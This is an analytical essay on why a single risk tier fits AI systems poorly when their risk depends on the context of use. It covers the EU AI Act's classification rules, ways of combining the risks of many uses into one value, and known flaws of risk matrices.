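# Why a single risk tier misfits AI systems whose risk depends on context

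## What a risk tier is and what it assumes

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories, each with its own duties, into which a law or a company policy places an AI system. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the Council of the EU presents as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The tier determines whether a firm is barred from selling a product, must first meet a list of requirements, or can go ahead with few rules or none. Companies apply similar schemes to themselves. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for instance, covers AI agents (programs that act through software tools with some independence) that an organisation builds for its own use, and sorts them into low, medium and high risk.

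Suppose three organisations use the same large language model, with the same weights. An advertising agency uses it to draft slogans, a retailer to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and a hospital to advise a nurse on drug doses. A bad slogan embarrasses the agency, and somebody will probably read it before it runs. A bad ranking can lose an applicant a job, and the applicant may never learn why. If the errors are linked to sex or ethnicity, they will recur across the whole pool. A wrong dose can kill the patient. If a scheme gives the model, or a product built on it, a single tier, that tier has to cover all three uses.

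### Risk, severity and context of use

Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it in almost those words, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, has an equivalent definition. Severity depends on how grave the harm would be for each person, how many people it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it.

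The formula is less exact than it looks. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each be read in several ways, and that the EU institutions have so far published no method for the calculation. To calculate a probability, one must first specify the event. For the dosing adviser, that event might be one wrong recommendation, one injured patient, or at least one injury in the hospital in a year, and the three probabilities will differ a great deal. Severity is even harder to specify, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A hospital can count overdoses, but it is much less clear what unit would measure an injury to someone's right to equal treatment.

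Context of use means who uses a system, for what task, on whom, with what permissions and what human checks. According to NIST, AI risk arises from the interplay between a system's technical features and factors such as who operates it and in what social setting. A nurse on a ward where a pharmacist reviews every order has a second chance to catch a wrong dose. A carer working alone at night in a nursing home may have none, so the probability of harm would differ even if the model, the question and the answer were identical.

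### Model, system and use

A label can attach to a model, to a system built on it, or to a particular use of that system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes working definitions of the first two. A model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the arrangement of computations that uses them). A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only once someone adds components such as a user interface. A use is a task that someone carries out with a system in some context.

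The Act adds two terms for versatile technology. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can itself serve many purposes, such as a public chatbot. The hospital's dosing tool may use the same model as the chatbot, but it is not a general-purpose AI system if it only advises on doses. Agents need no separate category here, since the European Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because of its interface.

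The boundary is blurrier in practice than these definitions suggest. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and found the two terms ambiguous and inconsistent at the boundary between them. Two of their cases show why the difference can matter. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data behind its underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures to it, but these did not remove any personal data the model had already absorbed. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn the material out.

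Tier schemes often mix these objects implicitly. The Council of the EU says the Act's risk levels apply to "specific uses of AI", but it lists both recruitment, which is a use, as high risk and chatbots, which are a type of system, as limited risk. A chatbot that ranks job applicants fits both descriptions.

### What tiers are for

Regulators and safety teams don't have nearly enough time to examine every AI system. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources and makes triage impractical, and it advises organisations to set priorities by assessed risk. Sorting systems into tiers is a way to do this that takes little effort. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into the minimal tier, for which the EU AI Act introduces no rules, so officials can focus on the rest.

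Tiers also let a provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, look up its duties and budget for them before design begins. This is especially useful in the EU, where providers largely classify their own systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave that judgement to the provider, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, and offer practical examples. A small company without a risk department can work from a list of examples, but would struggle to produce a defensible probability distribution over injuries. Providers still cannot be fully certain of their duties, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

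The remaining purpose of risk tiers is to keep regulation proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as matching each level to a strategy: a ban where the legislator wants to avoid a risk altogether, mandatory requirements where it wants to reduce one, and no intervention where the burden of rules would outweigh their benefits. On this reading, the legislator should weigh the burden on providers, regulators and deployers (the parties that use a system in their own work) as well as the harm. Rules suited to drug dosing would burden the advertising agency and protect hardly anyone.

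A rough sorting may be enough for all of these purposes. Tier schemes should be judged by whether they assign the right duties, which is a lower standard than measuring risk precisely.

### Three premises

The single-label assumption holds that one tier describes a system's risk well enough to decide what duties apply to it. It breaks down into three premises:

1. Each system has one dominant level of risk. Either its uses are similarly risky, or one of them outweighs the rest so heavily that duties chosen for that use suit the whole system.
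2. Someone can know that level before deployment.
3. The level stays stable afterwards.

A spam filter satisfies all three. It does one job on one kind of input, and it can go wrong by letting junk through or hiding a real message. The hidden message may be a court summons or a hospital appointment, but that happens too rarely to change which duties make sense. Its makers may retrain it every week as spammers change their methods, but its job and the stakes stay the same. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists email spam filters among the applications that present no particular risks.

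A lift controller also satisfies the premises, although its failure can kill. Its engineers know the shaft's height, the load limit and the doors in advance, and nobody can repurpose it to screen job applicants. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists lifts and their safety components among the regulated products, and an AI controller that serves as a safety component is high-risk under the Act if the lift must pass a third-party conformity assessment. One label fits the lift controller as well as it fits the spam filter because both have a narrow, fixed context of use, and the level of risk has little to do with it.

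The first premise fails when one company sells the same general-purpose assistant to the agency, the retailer and the hospital. A low tier leaves patients and applicants unprotected, and a high tier makes the agency pay for safeguards against overdoses. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines that even a single intended purpose can cover many contexts and applications. One could keep the premise by rating the system according to its most dangerous use, but one would then have to justify that choice of aggregation rule, the rule that combines the risks of many uses into one value.

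The second premise fails when whoever assigns the tier cannot see how the system is used. Developers distribute general-purpose models through programming interfaces and as direct downloads, and other firms build on them. In *Framing Risk*, a chapter of its framework, NIST says that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it, and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites reports of mental and physical harm to chatbot users, and notes that long conversations weaken a model's safety training in ways its developers had not anticipated.

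A provider's foresight can be useful even if it is incomplete. According to the same essay, car manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, whether or not a contract forbids it. The AI Act similarly refers to reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that sells an assistant to hospitals should expect nurses to ask it about doses. The assumption that providers can foresee how their systems will be used is weakest for models that pass through several intermediaries before reaching users.

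The third premise holds least well for agents. An agent that drafts supplier emails carries little risk while a clerk reads and sends them. If the company later lets the agent send the emails itself, and then lets it approve invoices, each change raises the risk even though the model stays the same. Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, users should reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, which implies that a tier can become out of date. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once it becomes part of a larger chain of decisions. The paper adds that tiers can also become inaccurate through evasion, when firms split up or rebrand systems to stay below a threshold while the harm stays about the same.

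The AI Act provides for "substantial modifications", which Article 3 defines as unplanned changes to a system already on the market that affect its compliance or alter its intended purpose. This definition covers only changes to the system itself. If the hospital stops having a pharmacist review the nurse's orders, the risk to patients rises even though the system has not changed.

### Two different complaints

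Critics of risk tiers tend to conflate two objections. The first is that tiers are too coarse and group together cases that deserve different treatment. The second is that the label is applied to the wrong thing, usually a model or a general-purpose system, when the risk depends on the use. Splitting each tier into ten finer ones would meet the first objection but not the second.

The EU's treatment of human review shows how coarse a tier can be. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines make human involvement irrelevant to high-risk status, because it cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. So software that ranks job applications stays in the same tier whether a recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as a second opinion or rejects the bottom half unread. The scheme is right to classify by use, but it ignores this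 difference within a use. There is a decent reason to ignore it, because if a human check lifted the system out of the tier, the duties that could keep the check in place would no longer apply. The Act also allows some adjustment within the tier. Gasiola and colleagues note that its requirements scale with a system's intended purpose and the concrete risks it poses.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, is the best-known statement of the objection that risk tiers rate the wrong object. Its central example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email can be perfectly ordinary. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails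 at all. Adding more tiers of model risk would not help, because what separates marketing from fraud lies outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong with the system or the deployment. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because where a safeguard works best is a separate question from where a risk can have a single value. A developer may sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests for every customer, but that would not show that the model has the same level of risk for all of them.

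The two complaints need different fixes. Finer tiers or a continuous scale address the first. Labeling the use instead of the model or product addresses the second, but can leave the first unresolved. For example, a scheme with a single high tier for "advice on drug doses" labels the use, but still gives the supervised ward and the unattended nursing home the same rating.

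## How many uses become one label

To give a whole AI system one risk tier, a scheme combines the risks of the system's many uses into one value, then compares that value with cut-points, which mark where one tier ends and the next begins. Legislators and companies seldom write these steps out, but anyone who calls a product with many uses "low risk" has in effect taken both.

The risk of a use depends on both the system and the context, so it can be written as R(system, context). A tier depends on the system alone, so the aggregation rule has to remove the context from the calculation.

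### Combining the uses

An invented example makes the rules easy to compare. A company sells one assistant, which its customers use 1,000,000 times a year for three purposes. The scheme has two tiers, and "high" starts at 0.1 units per use. A "unit" is a common measure of harm, which would be hard to agree on in practice.

| Use | Share of uses | Uses a year | Expected harm per use | Expected harm a year |
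|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting slogans | 98% | 980,000 | 0.0001 | 98 |
| Ranking job applicants | 1.9% | 19,000 | 1 | 19,000 |
| Advising on drug doses | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| All uses | 100% | 1,000,000 | about 0.029 | 29,098 |

The average rule multiplies the risk of each use by its share and adds the results: 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.019 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.029. The total is below 0.1, so the assistant is labeled low-risk. That label fits the slogans, but ranking and dosing, which make up 2% of the uses, are each above 0.1 and together account for 99.7% of the expected harm.

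The average also changes when customers use the assistant differently. Suppose dose advice grows to 1% of uses and drafting falls to 97.1%. The average rises to about 0.119, which puts the assistant in the high-risk tier although the model hasn't changed. The tier changes once dose advice passes roughly 0.8% of uses, a share the company may have no way of observing. The company could also return the assistant to the low-risk tier without making anyone safer. If it offered free slogan-writing and this added 200,000 drafting uses, the average would fall to 0.099, even with just as many risky rankings and doses as before.

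A related weakness appears within a single use. Gasiola and colleagues describe expected risk as the probability of each possible harm times its severity, summed over all the harms. This is a kind of average, and they point out that an extreme harm can come out as minimal risk if it is improbable enough. They read the AI Act as putting severity first for this reason. In the example, the averaging happens twice, over the outcomes of each use and then over the uses, so a fatal overdose can be missed at either stage.

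One could instead rate the system by its most common use. That gives 0.0001, which stays low even after dose advice has grown tenfold. This rule is easy to apply, since a provider usually knows what most customers do with its product, and it describes what a typical user will encounter. But it does little to protect anyone else, because a system with 51% drafting and 49% dose advice would still be rated low-risk.

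The maximum rule scores a system by its riskiest use, regardless of how common that use is. The assistant scores 10 and is high-risk in both versions of the example, and more slogan-writing would not lower the score. US federal agencies apply a similar rule to their information systems under the FIPS 199 standard. The standard, as quoted by the software vendor Knox Systems, uses the "high water mark" among the types of information on a system, so one high rating makes the entire system high-impact. A Temple University course page calls this the "take high" principle.

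The maximum rule makes sense for an information system, because an intruder who gets in through a less sensitive part may reach the sensitive files. The assistant's uses aren't connected in that way, so a slogan written for the agency doesn't affect a patient in the hospital. Yet the rule still imposes duties designed for drug dosing on 980,000 drafting uses a year. Whether that is reasonable depends on how burdensome the safeguards are.

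People can ask almost any general-purpose assistant about a dose of paracetamol. If a system's riskiest use sets its tier, and one such question in a million counts as a use, then almost all general-purpose assistants are high-risk and the tier no longer distinguishes between them. To be workable, the rule needs a list of uses that count or a minimum share below which a use is ignored, and people will then argue about what belongs on the list or where to set the minimum.

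Adding up the harm instead of averaging it would avoid dilution, but it would penalise widely used tools. A tool that only drafts slogans would cause 30,000 units of expected harm a year if people used it 300 million times, slightly more than the assistant causes across all its uses, including rankings and doses. Totals help a regulator find where most harm occurs, but they are less useful for deciding what requirements a product should meet before a hospital can buy it.

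The probability of harm also depends on whether it is measured per use or per year. Suppose one dose recommendation in 10,000 injures a patient, and the recommendations are independent. The probability of an injury is 0.01% per recommendation, about 10% in a year with 1,000 recommendations, and 63% in a year with 10,000. A provider that may choose the unit can therefore choose the tier, and Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of manoeuvre "risk hacking". They add that a provider could benefit from collecting little data, because on one reading of probability a harm nobody has recorded has probability zero.

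### Cutting the scale

Once the scheme has a value, it needs cutoffs to turn that value into a label. In the example, every value from 0 to 0.1 gets the same label. A use at 0.09 is 900 times as risky as a use at 0.0001, but both are labeled low-risk. Uses at 0.09 and 0.11 fall into different tiers. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) uses the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating. Any scheme with a few categories, including credit ratings, has some range compression. This does no harm if the same duties suit everything in the category.

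The order of the two steps also matters. If an organisation labels each use before combining them, it has one "low" and two "highs" but no longer has the sizes of the risks, so it cannot calculate an average. It can only count labels or take the highest. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) quote an international standard on risk assessment, according to which nobody can define how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one.

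In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that established risk management allows several values for a risk rather than requiring one. They warn that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They also report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk expressed as a probability distribution, a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a risk matrix.

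### Risk matrices

Few organisations have a number like 0.029 to compare with a cutoff. They usually rate probability and severity separately, on scales of a few steps each, and look up the result in a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side, severity along the other and a risk category in each cell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. Engineers, hospitals and armed forces have used risk matrices for far longer, so there is much more evidence about how they go wrong than about AI tiers.

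The risk matrix from the Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports Northern Ireland's health service, is typical. Staff score likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two. A product of 1–3 is low risk, 4–6 moderate, 8–12 high and 15–25 extreme. The 25 combinations of scores give only 14 different products, which are grouped into these four grades.

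Some of the resulting ties are odd. A rare catastrophic event and an almost certain negligible one both score 5, which is moderate. A likely minor harm scores 8, which is high, so it is graded above the rare catastrophe. Whether that order is right depends on how much worse "catastrophic" is than "minor", which their consequence scores of 5 and 2 don't measure. Suppose each step in consequence means ten times the harm and each step in likelihood means five times the probability. The rare catastrophe then carries eight times the risk of the likely minor harm, despite its lower grade.

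Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the scores are ordinal, meaning they put the steps in order without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying the words "high" and "moderate", but it seems reasonable when the words are replaced with a 3 and a 2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that also does this. The company multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give every hazard a score between 1 and 64, and then categorises the cumulative risk of the product. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, only 16 of those 64 scores can occur.

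Krisper also repeats an example of Cox's that uses the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class, but a one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the matrix rates the one-ounce leak a medium risk and the ten-pound leak a high risk. Over a week, the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the other. The matrix gets the order wrong because the user rates severity per event and the frequency scale stops at "frequent". The same mistake would underrate the risk of an AI system that does a small wrong to thousands of applicants a week.

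### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox defined risk as probability times consequence, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked when a risk matrix would agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the argument, which rests on three conditions. In what follows, the lowest category is green, the highest is red and anything in between is yellow.

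- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If probability and consequence both rise gradually, the rating cannot jump from green to red without passing through yellow.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get equal colours, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for red and green, because no grid can achieve it everywhere.

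Risks of equal size lie on a curve (probability × consequence = constant) that slopes downwards across the grid. The cells' edges are vertical and horizontal, so the curve cannot follow them.

Weak consistency alone implies that no red cell can share an edge with a green one. If it did, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would pass through both cells, and some points in the green cell would have higher risk than some points in the red cell. It also implies that no red cell can be in the row of lowest probability or the column of lowest consequence, because the curve for some very small risk passes through every cell of that row and column, including the green one in the corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

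If the steps are equal, only one way of colouring a 3×3 grid in three colours meets all three conditions. The lowest row and the lowest column are green, the top corner cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A 4×4 grid also has just one, with a red block of four cells in the top corner.

Even a matrix that meets Cox's conditions ranks some risks in the wrong order. In the 3×3 version, a harm of the greatest possible severity with a probability of 0.3 has a risk of 0.3, but it falls in the bottom row and is green. A harm with a probability and a consequence of 0.35 each has a risk of only 0.12, but it is yellow. Cox's conditions permit this because they require red risks to be higher than green ones but don't require the same of yellow risks. A sensible matrix for drug doses would need unequal steps, because no hospital would put a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome in its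 lowest category.

### How a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox's most striking result needs only a 2×2 matrix and some simple algebra. Cut both scales at 0.5. A risk that is above 0.5 on both is high, a risk above 0.5 on one is medium and the rest are low. Now suppose that severe harms are rarer than mild ones, according to the rule

probability = 0.75 − consequence.

If c is the consequence, the risk is c × (0.75 − c). It is zero at c = 0, rises to about 0.141 at c = 0.375 and falls back to zero at c = 0.75.

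A risk is rated low when neither its probability nor its consequence exceeds 0.5. The consequence must therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.5, because a smaller consequence would push the probability above 0.5. The risk is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at both ends of that range and higher in between, so every low-rated risk lies between 0.125 and 0.141.

No point on the curve is rated high, because the two values add up to 0.75 and cannot both exceed 0.5. The parts of the curve where c is below 0.25 or above 0.5 are rated medium, and the risk there is always less than 0.125. Every risk rated medium is therefore smaller than every risk rated low. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because using it to rank a medium risk against a low one would give the wrong answer every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

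The reversal depends on a negative correlation between probability and severity. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. The three uses in the invented example follow a similar pattern, from frequent, trivial drafting to rare, dangerous dosing. The same problem could affect a rating scheme that scores how often people use a system for a task and how bad a mistake would be.

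The other errors can occur without any special correlation. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example, less than 10%. The rest include pairs that share a category and pairs whose categories overlap.

### Tests on real data and real readers

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether the reversal occurs in real data. They rated 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996 and a matrix adapted from the UK's National Health Service. Probability and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the pattern Cox warned about. The matrix compressed the range, giving the same low rating to risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But it did not reverse the categories. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, well above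 any risk rated low.

The researchers produced a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four more points from it. Two of these points were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10. I read this as modest support for Cox, because a reversal can occur with realistic numbers, but the original dataset did not contain one even though it had the right correlation. The researchers also used their own judgement to assign severity, in powers of ten, so the calculated risks are not a very firm standard.

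*Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* reports a survey in which respondents placed probability words on a 100-point line. The current US military standard uses five of these words. On average, respondents placed "frequent" at 72.0, "probable" at 68.2, "occasional" near 40, "remote" at 19.9 and "improbable" at 18.2. A risk matrix that defines these five levels by words alone therefore has only about three distinct levels.

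Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people for *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). Participants saw information about flood risks in either a matrix or a short text, then answered questions about it. The matrix was not always better than the text. When the scale was not linear, labels that grew in proportion to the quantities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) helped people more than plain 1 to 5 labels. These results concern how well people understand a matrix and leave open whether they make better decisions with one.

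JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices. The reviewers found no published study showing that matrices improve risk management decisions. Most of the papers coloured their grids inconsistently, and slightly changing the category ranges could greatly change the priorities. In one matrix, the top class covered all losses from $20 million up, including a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout.

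### What defenders reply

*The risk of using risk matrices* (Thomas, 2013) concludes that these problems are inherent in the structure of a matrix and that engineers should use other methods. Defenders of matrices think this goes too far. Talbot, a practitioner who also promotes risk assessment software, objects in *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023) that the critics chose badly designed matrices, that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 grid, and that multiplying the scores is a misuse. Talbot adds that a matrix takes few resources for simple risks and that competent assessors combine it with other evidence.

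The complaint about 2×2 grids is fair about the extreme reversal, but the 3×3 grid that meets all of Cox's conditions still misorders some risks. Better-designed bands help more. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a likelihood band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and a severity band from 1 to 10 deaths or equivalent injuries. If every band covers a factor of ten, equal risks lie along straight diagonals, and one can add the step numbers instead of multiplying them. Each cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, but it can overlap only with cells on its own diagonal and the ones next to it, so a risk two diagonals higher is larger. However, people find such scales hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, against 93% for linear ones.

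Another reply rejects Cox's standard, which counts a rating as wrong when it disagrees with probability times consequence. An organisation may have good reasons to act on something else. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) develops a framework for weather warnings in which the matrix sets the rule for when to warn, and scores forecasters against that rule. Ranking risks by probability times consequence is inconsistent with the framework, and the paper regards this inconsistency as the essence of Cox's criticism. The defence works only if the matrix is an adequate model of the risk, so whoever draws the matrix has to justify each cell as a decision.

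Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, provided that the results inform decisions and do not drive them. Talbot (2018) similarly says that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. These are good defences of a matrix in a workshop, where somebody can overrule a rating that looks wrong. They are much weaker for a risk tier, because the category determines the duties.

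### When one label is enough

One label is enough when risk varies little across a system's uses compared with the width of a tier. If the least and most risky uses fall in the same tier, then the average, the most common use and the maximum do too. The choice among these three aggregation rules, which determined the label in the invented example, therefore makes no difference, and customers can shift among these uses without changing the tier.

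A tool's spread of risk and a tier's width can both be measured as ratios. Suppose each tier covers a hundredfold range of risk and a tool's riskiest use is twice as risky as its safest. If the tool is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a cut-point separates its uses is about 15% (log 2 ÷ log 100). For the assistant, dose advice carries 100,000 times the risk of drafting, so no placement of the cut-points could put both in one such tier.

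A narrow tool can still have uses on both sides of a cut-point, some at 0.09 and others at 0.11. A single label misclassifies some of them, but the harm is usually small. If the legislator has put the cut-point where the benefit of the extra duties roughly equals their burden, misclassifying a use close to it makes little difference. The harm is large when a use is far from the cut-point and on the opposite side from its label, like dose advice under a low tier.

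Wider tiers would let more systems fit all their uses within one tier, but would also put more unlike risks under the same duties. Narrower tiers would require more categories, and *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* reports that extra categories can make the final estimate less reliable when data are scarce, though having few categories can lead to low resolution and overestimated risk. If the top tier has no upper limit, any two uses above its cut-point share it, however different they are. A tier's width should therefore be judged by the range of risk over which the same duties make sense.

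## How the EU AI Act gives a system its tier

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines to include "the specific context and conditions of use". A company that sells a slogan writer, a tool for ranking job applicants and a dose adviser therefore has three systems, each with its own tier, even if the same language model runs all of them. In principle, the Act therefore needs no aggregation rule. This is the strongest defence of the Act against the complaint that risk tiers rate the wrong object, because the tier applies to a purpose, which includes some of the context.

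The defence is strong for products with a narrow purpose. Their providers work through the Act (official text on EUR-Lex) in a fixed order, and the three products end up in different tiers.

### Banned practices

Article 5 comes first because it bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of these bans depend on how a system is used. A retailer may not use cameras to infer its warehouse staff's moods, except for medical or safety reasons. An advertising agency may run the same software on volunteers watching a commercial, but the system then counts as high-risk because emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

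The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ninth ban, along with several other amendments to the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. None of the three products involves a banned practice, so their providers move on to Article 6.

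### Regulated products and listed uses

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The dose adviser falls under this route because software that informs treatment decisions is normally a medical device, and EU law requires third-party assessment for all but the least risky devices.

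The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference.

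In a lift, the definition covers software that monitors the brakes but not software that sends cars to busy floors. Maintenance software is harder to place. It is an efficiency tool if it only plans the engineers' visits, but its failure could injure someone if the engineers stop inspecting the cables because it has reported no wear. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raised this problem in July 2026, when it asked the Commission for clearer criteria on predictive maintenance.

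The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes ranking job applicants, under employment, but not writing slogans or giving ordinary advice on drug doses. Drug-dose advice is the most likely of the three to kill someone, but it is high-risk only because medical device law covers it.

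### Four ways off the list

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which are easiest to see in recruitment software:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting every CV into the same format.
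- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. A check for drift in last year's hiring decisions might qualify.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

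A system with a listed use is always high-risk, regardless of the four exceptions, if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance at work. Ranking applicants involves profiling, so the ranking tool can't qualify for any of the exceptions. The check for drift can stay exempt only if it analyzes decisions in bulk, because scoring each recruiter's habits could amount to profiling the recruiters.

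These exceptions are a point in the Act's favour. They separate recruitment software that tidies up applications from recruitment software that judges them, based on how much the software affects the decision.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty in 2026 but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not high-risk, or list the countries where they sell it. Outsiders can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its argument. National authorities can request the full assessment.

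### Extra duties and changes of purpose

The transparency duties in Article 50 can apply on top of high-risk status, although the Commission's pyramid shows "limited risk" as a level below "high risk". Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form machines can detect. Deployers must disclose that deepfakes and some published texts were generated or altered by AI, and must tell people when emotion recognition is used on them.

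A chatbot that interviews job applicants therefore has two sets of duties, one because it evaluates applicants and one because it talks to them. In this respect, the Act is less of a single-label scheme than its pyramid suggests. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before they began to apply.

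A system's tier can also change after the sale. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. If the retailer buys the slogan writer and starts ranking applicants with it, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original company stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must hand over technical documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them, but it kept the exemption for an original company that has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

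Article 25 is a sensible answer to the problem of outdated labels, because the retailer knows that it is using a slogan writer to rank applicants, and the company that sold the tool may not.

### A system sold for everything

The defence is weaker when a provider sells a system without a specific purpose. Suppose the company combines its three products into one assistant and advertises it as help with any task at work. That stated purpose includes no context that could determine a tier.

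Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, covers AI systems with several purposes, including general-purpose AI systems. A system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes or agrees about it, including the instructions, terms of service and sales material. If these documents present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the whole system is high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

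If the assistant's terms exclude no uses, the assistant is high-risk, because ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee. Dose advice may not add a second reason, since medical device law has its own definition of intended purpose, but one high-risk use is enough. The company then needs a risk management system, technical documentation, logging and provisions for human oversight, even though its customers use the product to draft slogans 98% of the time. Taken literally, the rule also makes the advertising agency the deployer of a high-risk system, with its own duties.

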